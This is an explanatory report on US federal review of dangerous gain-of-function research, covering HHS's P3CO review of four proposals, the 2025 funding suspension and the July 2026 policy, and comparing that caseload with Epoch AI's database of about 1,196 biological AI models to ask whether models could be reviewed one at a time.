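# HHS gain-of-function review and the number of new biological AI models

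## What is HHS gain-of-function review, and why compare it with AI models?

Gain-of-function research is laboratory work that alters an organism's genes to give it a new trait or strengthen an existing one. Most of it is harmless. For example, putting the human insulin gene into a bacterium so that it makes insulin is a gain-of-function experiment. The phrase became political because a small part of the field alters viruses or bacteria in ways that could make them more dangerous to people. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds much of the country's research on infectious disease. Since 2017 it has had a special review for the riskiest of these proposals before any money goes out, and four projects have been through it.

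Biological AI models learn from protein sequences, genomes or measurements of pathogens to make predictions or designs. One database lists 1,196 released between September 2024 and early 2026. Some could in principle help a person make a pathogen more dangerous, which is the harm HHS set up its review to prevent. Comparing the number of new models with the number of experiments HHS has reviewed helps assess whether the US government could review models one at a time, as HHS does with experiments.

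### The research and its dangerous part

The best-known gain-of-function case is from 2011, when two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu until it passed between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do. When the wild virus broke out in Hong Kong in 1997, people caught it from live poultry, but there was no evidence that they gave it to each other. The authorities stopped the outbreak by emptying every poultry market and chicken farm.

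Defenders of such experiments argue that scientists who know the dangerous mutations can recognize them when they appear in nature. Critics answer that a virus made in a laboratory could escape or be stolen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). It found broad consensus that the work carries safety and security risks, but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

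Definitions of dangerous gain-of-function research vary. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small subset of work that could produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic because it would both spread easily among people and make them very ill. GAO uses the same term much more loosely, for any change to a microorganism that could raise the risk of illness or death in humans. Making a slow-spreading bacterium somewhat more virulent would count under GAO's definition but not the advisory board's.

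HHS built its review around the narrow idea, which it defines more exactly with the term *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen*. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause severe disease or death. It is enhanced when laboratory work has increased its transmissibility or virulence. Strains that circulate in nature do not count, however dangerous they are. When a funding agency such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) expects a proposal to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it refers the proposal to HHS, where a group of experts weighs the risks, the benefits and the researchers' ability to work safely. Officials call this process P3CO, for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight.

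Dual-use research of concern is an older, broader category that overlaps with gain-of-function research. It covers life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. An experiment that makes the Ebola virus more harmful can fall into this category even if the altered virus could not start a pandemic.

### What biological AI models do

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a job that could once take a laboratory months or years. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on DNA from across the tree of life. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or write new stretches of DNA. EVEscape, from Harvard Medical School and the University of Oxford, estimates which mutations would let a virus evade the antibodies people already have.

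The last example is dual use, because a vaccine maker can read a ranking of likely escape mutations as a warning and a person with bad intentions could read it as a list of changes to try. Someone still has to build the altered pathogen, grow it and test whether the prediction holds. HHS review applies at this stage, when a named laboratory asks for a grant to do a particular experiment. A model isn't tied to a single experiment. If its developers publish the weights (the learned parameters needed to run it), anyone can copy it, run it or train it further, for purposes its makers never considered.

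### The policies, from the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

In the fall of 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments it expected to make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause lasted until 2017. That year, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) recommended that departments set up their own reviews of such work before funding it, and HHS adopted its P3CO Framework, which established its review.

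In May 2024 OSTP combined the rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens into a single policy, to take effect a year later. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing OSTP to replace that policy and agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH suspended funding for the projects concerned in June 2025. When GAO reported in January 2026, the suspension was still in place and OSTP had not issued the replacement policy.

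Six months later, on July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The twelve-page document adds a ban to the existing system of review, so federal agencies may no longer fund dangerous gain-of-function research. Research must meet two conditions to fall under this definition. It must involve a biological agent and seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. It must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", which include damage to health, agriculture or the economy.

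Projects that only might reach one of those outcomes go to review. The scientist who leads the project first attests in writing whether it meets either definition. If it may, the scientist and a committee of at least five qualified members at the same institution draft an initial risk-benefit assessment. If an agency then considers funding the work, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments to avoid banned research. The agency forwards both to a new independent third-party body that serves the whole government and recommends for or against the work, within 90 days where practicable. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists declared no concern.

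The new definition covers far more research than the old review did. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, 40 projects that agencies halted in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to discourage infectious-disease research altogether.

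The July policy is in force as of December 2026. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by HHS's emergency-preparedness agency, confirms that the July policy replaces the 2024 policy. It also replaces the dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 and the 2017 OSTP guidance. The July policy does not list HHS's own P3CO Framework among those it replaces, though the Framework is based on the 2017 guidance. HHS may therefore not have formally rescinded the Framework, but a proposal that would once have gone to P3CO review should now go to the new body.

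It is harder to tell whether that body exists yet. The policy gave agencies until October 18, 90 days, to create it. The policy also sets two conflicting deadlines for guidance to institutions, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, uses the 120-day deadline, which fell on November 17. The policy names no effective date, so that deadline is probably why Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) said the policy would take effect in mid-November.

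The 2025 suspension ends only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. Until then, the flagged projects stay paused, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a page from NIH's science-policy office. By early December there was no public sign of the guidance or the review body, so the suspension has probably outlasted its deadlines. This inference rests on the lack of public announcements, and a little-publicized notice from one agency would overturn it.

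### Computational work under these policies

The 2024 policy did not require review of purely computational research, but it encouraged institutions to monitor computer models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

The successor policy has one paragraph on computational work. The policy applies when a scientist proposes to create or modify a biological agent in a way that meets its definitions, even if the idea came from a computer. Computation alone is "not prohibited by this policy", whether a team develops models and software or uses them to design new agents. The only exception is work with an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person on a list that the government keeps for security reasons. A laboratory in Boston could therefore use federal money to design an altered virus on a computer, and the policy would apply only when it asked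 to build one.

Research that is "not prohibited" may still need review. The policy counts genomics and bioinformatics as life-sciences research, and institutions with federal funds must check all their life-sciences research against its definitions. On a plain reading, then, a team that trains a genome model with a federal grant still has to sign an attestation. The team can truthfully attest that its work meets neither definition, because both require research "with a biological agent", meaning a microorganism, infectious material or a component of these, and model weights are none of these. The model would then never reach the review body, except perhaps in a random audit. The policy's phrase "negative societal consequences" could complicate this because it may include information hazards, meaning harm from knowledge getting out, but a project must also meet the other half of the definition.

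The policy also binds only institutions that receive federal money. Others are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping the research everywhere would require new legislation, a point that Jones Day (2026), an international law firm, highlighted for its clients in November. A company that trains a biological model with private capital therefore falls outside the policy for two reasons.

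For AI itself, the policy says OSTP will convene a group of officials from several agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group nothing to approve or refuse and doesn't require it to examine any particular model. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) therefore overstates the group's role when it describes a new oversight body that will review the technology's use and development.

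### Who wants models reviewed

Pressure to bring AI under the rules on dangerous biology has come from several sides and in different forms. In *Nature*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that policies on dual-use research of concern should reflect the emerging risks from AI, while acknowledging that modifying viruses benefits society. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, Homeland Security News Wire's November 2026 digest of writing on biological threats, quotes the proposal. Norman and Bailey's proposal comes closest to a call for dual-use review of models, but the passage quoted in the digest does not specify who would examine a model or when.

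The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic support a check at a later stage, when someone orders synthetic DNA. Nextgov reported that in June 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei joined scientists and other executives in an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online orders. They argued that AI may weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most hands. Screening orders would catch a dangerous design when someone tries to have it made, whichever model it came from, without anyone having to judge the models themselves.

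RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) treats AI as a reviewer rather than as something to be reviewed. It recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research, which both human experts and AI systems could apply when reviewing research proposals. None of these policy proposals would put a biological model through P3CO review, so comparing the number of HHS cases with the number of models explores a question of scale and does not evaluate a pending plan.

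### Throughput and capacity

The comparison also depends on whether HHS's four cases measure the review's throughput or its capacity. Throughput is the number of cases it completes in a year, while capacity is the number it could complete in a year with its present staff and procedure.

Suppose a review board works on five cases at a time and takes 90 days over each, the target for the new government-wide body. It gets through about four rounds a year, so its capacity is about 20 cases. If agencies send it one proposal in a year, its throughput is one, and an outsider who knew only that figure would underrate the board by a factor of 20. If agencies send it 300, its throughput is 20 and 280 proposals are still waiting in December. After a second year like that the queue stands at 560. For a board that starts the year with no backlog:

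throughput = the smaller of (cases that arrive, capacity)

Throughput therefore shows capacity only when cases are waiting. Four projects since 2017 could mean that HHS's reviewers were slow or that they had almost nothing to do, and the number of referrals would show which. The 1,196 models are comparable to incoming cases, so dividing them by HHS's yearly throughput assumes that the reviewers were working at full capacity.

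## What has HHS reviewed, and why so little?

NIH has referred four proposals for P3CO review, and HHS has reviewed all four. GAO took the number of referrals from HHS's website in July 2025, and HHS still lists the same four projects. HHS has reviewed few proposals because few were referred, and there is no sign that a backlog ever built up. Referrals are low mostly because of what happens to proposals before they reach HHS.

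### From grant application to recommendation

An application for NIH funding first goes through peer review, in which other experts judge the science. NIH also asks these reviewers to look for hazards and to consider whether the training, protocols and containment are adequate. A proposal can go on to HHS review only if it passes peer review and an agency is considering funding it.

The next step is screening. Most of the relevant screening takes place at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Of NIH's 27 institutes and centers, NIAID is the most directly involved in research on potential pandemic pathogens, and it made the funding decision on all four projects.

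NIAID screens proposals in two stages, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the review's first five years. Program officers, who manage grants, flag proposals that might involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A NIAID committee then decides which to refer to HHS. NIAID advises its staff in writing to err on the side of inclusion.

GAO reported in 2026 that once the committee decides a proposal needs department-level review, the applicants can go ahead with that review, change or remove the experiments that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. HHS's count does not include proposals whose applicants drop the risky experiment at this point.

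A proposal that goes forward for review includes a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks. ASPR, HHS's emergency-preparedness agency, coordinates the review group. The Framework requires the group to have expertise in biosafety, biosecurity, medical countermeasures, law, ethics, public health and biodefense, among other fields, and to hear the funding agency's view. The chair picks the members and the head of ASPR confirms them. The chair told GAO that the members are HHS officials with suitable technical expertise. HHS keeps their names confidential, partly because staff have received threats over their supposed role in gain-of-function research.

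The group considers each proposal against eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, safer method would answer the same question equally well.
5. The investigator and the institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents or security breaches.
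6. The researchers will communicate their results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

HHS took these criteria almost word for word from the guidance that OSTP issued in January 2017. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reprints the principles from that guidance. Some criteria are easy to check, because peer reviewers have already decided whether the science is sound by the time a proposal arrives, and the type of funding is on record. Weighing benefits against risks is much harder, because the group has to compare the value of knowledge that doesn't exist yet with the risk of an accident. To decide whether a safer method exists, the group needs someone who knows the field well enough to redesign the experiment. Officials told GAO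 that, to assess an institution's competence, the group looks at its record of following biosafety and biosecurity rules. HHS does not publish how the group applies the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence it requires for each.

After its review, the group recommends whether HHS should fund the work and what the researchers should change. The recommendation isn't binding. While the government was drafting the 2017 guidance, the National Security Council concluded that only the funding agency has the authority to make an award or attach conditions to it. The agency makes the decision, reports it to the group and to OSTP, writes any conditions into the grant and checks that the scientists follow them. NIAID funded two projects after review with their enhanced-pathogen work intact. GAO found that the conditions on those projects, which included extra reporting requirements, matched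 the group's advice.

### The four cases

Two of the projects, both on avian influenza, are older than the Framework. *Mimicking evolution to define mechanisms of airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses* and *Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals* passed peer review in 2013 and received funding. The October 2014 pause then covered them, and the money went to other research within the same awards. In 2018, after HHS had adopted the Framework, the funding agency referred both to the HHS group. The group found them acceptable with changes intended to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and concluded that no safer method would work equally well. NIAID released the money in 2019.

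The pause accounts for more than three of the six years between peer review and that release. The review itself was much shorter. HHS has not published the dates on which the group received or decided any case, so only an upper limit on the review time can be calculated. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) reports that news of the approvals came out in January 2019. Even if both referrals arrived on the first day of 2018, the group took at most 13 months to review them.

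The project referred in 2019 belonged to the Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance (CEIRS), and only part of it involved enhanced pathogens. NIH funded the rest, and its support ended in March 2021, so the review must have finished before then. The proposal referred in 2024 was mainly enhanced-pathogen work. The group found that work unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID funded no part of the project. HHS does not release information about proposals it rejects, so the title and the pathogen are unknown. GAO saw the outcome on HHS's website in July 2025, so that review took at most about 19 months.

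| Project | Referred | HHS group's finding | What NIAID did | Longest possible review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H7N9 airborne transmission | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Released funds in 2019 | 13 months |
| Avian influenza in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Released funds in 2019; support ended August 2020 | 13 months |
| CEIRS influenza research | 2019 | Accounts conflict | Funded only the parts without enhanced pathogens | 27 months |
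| Untitled proposal | 2024 | Not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing | 19 months |

HHS has published two accounts of the 2019 case. On an earlier page, written when there were only three cases, HHS reported that the group found the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable with additional safeguards, but that NIAID moved all the money to approaches without such pathogens. GAO gave the same account in 2023 and added that NIH had adopted the group's recommendation in only two of the three cases. On its current page, HHS describes the enhanced-pathogen parts of both the 2019 and 2024 projects as "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed".

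Both versions could be literally true, since work that needs extra safeguards is not acceptable as proposed. But in the earlier version HHS's reviewers approved the experiments and NIAID gave them up anyway, while the current page implies that the reviewers objected. The earlier version is probably more accurate, because it is closer to the events and fits GAO's tally of adopted recommendations. The evidence isn't conclusive, since GAO examined documents only for the two funded projects and may have relied on officials for the third. If the earlier version is right, the group approved three of its four cases, all with conditions, rather than the two implied by the current page.

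### Why so few proposals reached HHS

The definition of an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen excludes most research that is dangerous. It usually excludes work with deadly viruses that spread poorly and work with unaltered natural strains.

A grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied coronaviruses in bats, shows how the definition worked in practice. NIH officials told GAO that the grant fell outside the Framework because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans, and so did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and because NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people. NIH relied on its ordinary grant oversight and never sent the grant to HHS for review. In the second year the researchers reported that they had built SARS-like chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from more than one virus. NIH saw a risk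 and added a condition to the third-year award, requiring the team to stop work on SARS-like or MERS-like chimeras if the altered viruses showed a certain increase in growth.

The Framework also exempts surveillance, including the sampling and sequencing of pathogens. It exempts work to develop and produce vaccines as well, such as making virus strains that replicate quickly, even though faster replication is a gain of function in the ordinary sense.

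An agency must refer any other research that is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. HHS never defined how likely that has to be. One expert told GAO that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS and CDC officials admitted that it left room for interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had found it necessary to write its own guidance. GAO recommended a clear standard in 2023. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not acted on it by December 2025.

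The choice of reading can change the number of referrals a great deal. Suppose NIAID has ten proposals, each with a 30 percent chance of producing an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A program officer who looks for "more likely than not" refers none of them. If the ten chances are independent, however, the probability that at least one experiment produces such a pathogen is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

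An officer who refers cases when in doubt might refer all ten. HHS would then have more cases from one batch than it has had in total since 2017, even though the science had not changed.

The other three HHS agencies that fund or conduct pathogen research sent no cases for review. CDC officials said the agency had received no funding requests for gain-of-function research as of September 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had funded none. GAO found in 2026 that ASPR refuses to fund any proposal that involves gain-of-function research.

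NIH identified 21 projects or awards that contained experiments subject to the 2014 pause. Only two of them later went through P3CO review, and HHS's list does not show what happened to the other 19. The pause applied whether or not the altered virus could cause a pandemic, so a project could fall under it without meeting the Framework's later definition.

NIH officials also told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents and toxins listed in the dual-use policies. These yearly figures overlap because a multiyear grant counts in each year it runs. As a rough illustration, if the number held steady at 250 and every project lasted five years, about 50 new projects would start each year. The six and a half years would then include about 575 different projects (250 already running plus 325 new ones), and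 four referrals would be less than 1% of them.

Most of these projects would never have been candidates for P3CO review. The dual-use list has 15 entries and includes toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. The list also omitted some agents HHS would have wanted to see, such as SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19. Altering that virus is one of the clearest ways to make an enhanced pathogen. The 200 to 300 projects show how much research on dangerous agents NIH supports, but not how many referrals it should have made.

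### Did risky work escape review?

Critics of the Framework believe the referral process limited what HHS reviewed. The group could review only what an agency referred, and that same agency was considering whether to fund the work. GAO concluded that, without a standard for "reasonably anticipated", HHS cannot ensure that agencies refer everything they should. GAO objected mainly to the vague threshold for referral and the secrecy of the review. It did not list a lack of independence as a shortcoming, since officials said that independent internal committees do the screening.

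The most troubling examples, including the EcoHealth chimeras, come from coronavirus research. In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted results from experiments on a chimera made from two strains of SARS-CoV-2. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, did not cover the work because the chimera contained nothing from the original SARS virus. The experiment cannot have gone through P3CO review either, since HHS's review group had seen only three proposals by that September, all of them on influenza. In 2021, CDC learned of another plan that could have enhanced SARS-CoV-2 only because an official at the institution volunteered the information. CDC then added certain SARS chimeras to the select agent list.

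These cases show that NIAID and the researchers' institutions decided among themselves whether the Framework applied, and HHS's experts had no chance to disagree, but they prove less than critics would like. In the EcoHealth case, NIH had a real argument from the Framework's text. GAO recounted in 2026 that Xing-Yi Ge and colleagues had isolated a coronavirus from horseshoe bats in 2013 that could infect human cells, but infecting cells in a dish is weaker evidence than infecting people. For the Boston experiment, the lack of review does not establish that the scientists expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.

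Inglesby and Lipsitch objected that the public could not check the cases HHS reviewed. The approvals reported in January 2019 came without notice or any description of the process. They wanted HHS to publish its reviewers' names, its calculation of risks and benefits, and any dissenting views before it released money. HHS officials later told GAO that they had to protect applicants' intellectual property, and NIH added that confidentiality lets reviewers criticize proposals candidly. Inglesby and Lipsitch had already accepted such privacy for ordinary grants, but not for an experiment that could start a pandemic, because it puts people other than the applicants at risk.

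HHS also had no way to review privately funded research. Officials at OSTP and the National Security Council could not tell GAO how much of this research exists. When the government drafted the 2017 rules, it assumed that federal agencies funded most research with enhanced pathogens. Some critics want a new national agency to oversee all research with these pathogens, regardless of who funds it.

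Many virologists see the narrow scope as a strength. In early 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity proposed removing the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023), in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, replied that these activities are the main defenses against a pandemic. Laboratories have to characterize new variants while the virus is spreading, because results months later are of little use to public health. They doubted that scientists could have tracked SARS-CoV-2 and developed vaccines so quickly in 2020 under the wider rules. They were also concerned about the yearly update of influenza vaccines, which depends on a surveillance network in many countries. They argued that even a fast review would slow this work, so any activity that needed one should at least be precisely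 defined.

Critics fear that one missed experiment could start a pandemic, while virologists fear delays to hundreds of harmless or useful ones. Past accidents don't settle the disagreement. None of the literature that GAO reviewed for its 2026 report identified an outbreak that definitely came from gain-of-function research of concern, though one of GAO's eight experts blamed COVID-19 on such research "beyond a reasonable doubt" and another considered a laboratory accident one of several plausible explanations. There is a solid practical case for exempting surveillance and vaccines, because the work is urgent and often routine. The undefined threshold for referral is harder to defend, because a clear standard would have helped both scientists and HHS, whether it raised or lowered the number of cases.

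### The 2025 sweep

The closest thing to a test under pressure came in 2025, when NIH had to search its research for "dangerous gain-of-function" projects. President Trump signed the executive order on May 5, and NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) followed two days later. A second notice on June 18 (NIH, 2025) required all awardees to check their own ongoing work, including unfunded collaborations, and report anything NIH had missed. They had until June 30, eight weeks after the order and 12 days after the notice. NIH said it would not consider requests for exceptions for work that met the order's definition.

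The search identified the 40 projects that remain on hold, about ten times as many as HHS had reviewed since 2017. The figure comes from a single 虎嗅网 article, but the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) described the suspension of "dozens of grants" in a July 29 letter on behalf of 40 organizations, and warned that the suspensions would slow the development of treatments and diagnostic tests.

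NIH could have paused fewer projects if it had accepted its own experts' judgment. According to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIAID staff listed every project that might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed those they did not consider dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate because the executive order left final decisions to the coming OSTP policy. NIH did not say how many projects were on either list.

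Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had judged safe. It argued that some of the paused tuberculosis studies were meant to weaken the bacterium and that others examined drug resistance that already exists in nature. The group has an interest in the grants, but its account is consistent with NIH's own. In both, experts distinguished among projects and a senior official set their distinction aside.

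The sweep shows that an agency can list suspect projects in weeks when it leaves the hard judgments for later. The projects have waited about a year and a half for someone to decide which ones are dangerous. The delay happened because NIH stopped its own staff from deciding and the independent body that was supposed to decide did not yet exist, not because reviewers were overworked.

The 2025 definition was much broader than the Framework's, so the tenfold difference does not mean that NIH had been hiding 36 cases from HHS. About half of the paused projects were tuberculosis studies, which would rarely have met the Framework's definition.

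### How many cases could the group have handled?

The HHS group had no new work for most of its existence. It received two referrals in 2018, one in 2019, none from 2020 through 2023 and one in 2024. The number of referrals, rather than the group's capacity, therefore limited it to about one case every two years.

The only firm evidence of the group's capacity is that it handled two cases within 13 months at most, in 2018 and January 2019, so it could manage at least about two a year. Both were influenza projects that had already passed peer review and followed a long national debate over the same kind of experiment, which may have made them easier to review than a new proposal on an unfamiliar pathogen. But they were also among the Framework's first cases, and the group had no precedents to work from. There is no comparable evidence of its maximum capacity. HHS has not published the group's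 size, how often it met or how many hours a review took, and it has reported no case that had to wait because reviewers were busy.

The number of cases HHS could review would also depend on what it wanted each review to include. If HHS had followed Inglesby and Lipsitch, each case would have required a published risk assessment, a majority of experts without ties to the funding agency, and the signature of the NIH director or the HHS secretary. They also proposed that state health authorities approve the experiments. Each step could improve a decision, but it would add work or another approval to wait for. The group's pace under a confidential procedure with HHS's own officials would therefore be a poor guide to its pace under a public procedure.

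The government-wide body created by the July 2026 policy is likely to receive far more cases. Under the old Framework, a proposal reached HHS only if NIAID sent it. Scientists and their institutions now have to judge their own work against a wider definition. If they get it wrong, they could lose funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and a false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that scientists have also complained that the policy's broad wording on risks and benefits makes it hard to know in advance whether an experiment breaks the rules. They therefore have a good reason to send doubtful projects to review. If the new body also received all 40 paused projects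 when it opened, it would have ten times as many cases on its first day as HHS's group had in its whole history. The time it took to clear them would give the first real measure of how many such cases a federal panel can decide in a year.

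## How many biological AI models are released each year?

The best available estimate is about 840 a year, but the true number could be as low as 500 or as high as 1,500, depending largely on what counts as a separate model. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's database of 1,196 models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in artificial intelligence, built the database with money from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the accompanying report by David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain, is dated February 20, 2026 on Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

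### How Epoch built the database

Developers don't have to register biological AI models, so Epoch counted them by searching Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of academic papers, and ChemRxiv, a site where chemists post papers before peer review. The searches combined terms for each type of model, such as "protein design", with terms such as "machine learning", and returned about 34,000 candidate papers.

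Most of those papers did not introduce a relevant model, so Epoch used language models to sort them. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled each paper yes, no or maybe based on its title and abstract. Epoch kept the maybes because missing a relevant paper would have been worse than screening an irrelevant one. A second screening used the full text. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, then extracted details of every AI model in the remaining papers, including its name, category, training data and any base model.

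Epoch's staff checked only a small part of these records by hand. They designated 72 models as "notable", usually because a prominent group had built them, the paper had appeared in *Nature* or *Science* or had more than 100 citations, or the code was popular on the code-sharing site GitHub. A researcher reviewed the paper behind each notable model and corrected the model's record. The other 1,124 records were annotated only by AI, apart from a check on entries that reported safeguards.

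Because so many of the screened papers were irrelevant, wrongly accepting even a small share of them could inflate the total a great deal. If the filters let through 1% of the roughly 33,000 irrelevant papers, and each produced one entry, about 330 of the 1,196 entries would not belong. Wrongly rejecting 10% of the relevant papers would leave out only about 130 models. These rates are illustrative, since Epoch's report gives no error rate. The real rate of false entries may be much lower because each paper had to pass two screenings.

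### From 1,196 models to a yearly rate

The database covers models released "around or after September 2024". Epoch recorded the papers' citation counts on February 2, 2026, and the latest entries include Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month. The period is therefore about 17 months:

1,196 ÷ 17 ≈ 70 models a month

1,196 ÷ 17 × 12 ≈ 844 models a year

Rounded, that is 840 a year. The 72 notable models work out to about 51 a year.

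The end date is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch does not say when it ran its literature search. It also added notable models by hand, so a few late releases could make the search period look longer than it was. If the search had stopped at the end of October 2025, it would have covered 14 months, and the rate would be about 1,025 models a year.

The start date is also uncertain, but this could make the rate too high rather than too low. Epoch usually used a paper's publication date as the model's release date, so a model that researchers posted online in early 2024 and published in a journal a year later could count as a new release.

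### What the models do

Epoch assigned each model to the one category that fit it best. Its report gives exact shares for only some categories, so the numbers below are approximate.

| Category | Share of database | Models | Models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering and small-molecule design | Nearly half | Just under 600 | About 400 |
| Genetic modification and genome design | 13% | About 155 | About 110 |
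| General-purpose models | About 13% | About 155 | About 110 |
| All other categories | About a quarter | About 300 | About 210 |

Protein engineering models design or analyze proteins. For example, a model might propose a protein that binds to a given site on a virus or cancer cell. Small-molecule models do similar work for the compounds that make up most drugs. Genetic modification models propose changes to DNA or RNA, or the guide sequences that direct the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The general-purpose category includes both large biological models such as Evo 2 and frontier chatbots, the most capable general language models.

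The remaining quarter covers viral vectors (altered viruses that carry genes into cells), vaccines and the immune system, research agents, and pathogen property prediction. The last category is the closest to the concerns behind P3CO review. It includes models that predict a pathogen's virulence, transmissibility and drug resistance, and which mutations would help it escape the immune system. Epoch describes this category as smaller than the design categories but does not give its share in the text of its report.

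The pathogen prediction category probably has between a few dozen and 150 models, or about 25 to 110 new ones a year. The upper end assumes that it is smaller than the genetic modification category, which has about 155 models. The lower end is a rough estimate from training data. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch could identify, 38 used GISAID, an archive of influenza and coronavirus sequences that mainly serves pathogen models. Some of those 38 may be vaccine models, and other pathogen models use different data.

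Developers made 253 of the 1,196 models, about one in five, by fine-tuning an existing model. For example, a team might take a model that has learned the general patterns of proteins and train it further on a small set of measurements to predict which enzymes will survive heat. The most common base model is ESM-2, a protein language model trained on millions of sequences. It is the base for 58 of the fine-tuned models, compared with 15 for ProtBERT and seven each for AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2. Over the same 17 months, developers released fine-tuned models at a rate of about 180 a year.

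The total is large partly because most biological models are cheap to make. Among the models whose training compute Epoch could estimate, the smallest needed about a day on a single graphics processor. The largest cost millions of dollars but used roughly a hundredth of the computing power behind frontier chatbots. Much of the training data is public. The most common source, used by 159 models, is the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures. University laboratories can therefore afford to build models, and universities produce the vast majority of those in the database. Epoch thinks the supply of good data limits progress more than computing power does.

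### What the count includes and leaves out

Epoch's database includes some frontier chatbots, which are trained on all kinds of text and are not biological AI models in the ordinary sense. Epoch included them because they can help with biology. It does not say how many it counted, but its percentages on safeguards imply about 22. That is less than 2% of the database, so removing them would hardly change the total.

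Research agents may inflate the count more. Epoch told Gemini to include programs that run an existing chatbot with biology-specific prompts and tools, even if nobody had trained a new model. The instructions also covered agents that analyze the risks of biological AI, so a program written to help regulators could count as one of the 1,196 models. Epoch does not report how many of the models are agents.

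Epoch also counted official variants separately, so a paper that introduced small, medium and large versions of one model would add three entries to the database. Scientists might think of these as a single model, and a reviewer could probably examine them together. But a larger version can sometimes do things that a smaller one can't, which is a reason to count each. It is hard to say how much counting variants separately raises the total without knowing how many model families the database contains.

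The database also includes models that developers described in a paper but did not release. Epoch found open weights for about 23% of models, or roughly 275, and public code for running the model for about 58%. The share with open weights is probably an underestimate, because Gemini could record them only when it found an explicit statement in the paper. A government that wanted to review models before release would need to know about the unreleased ones too.

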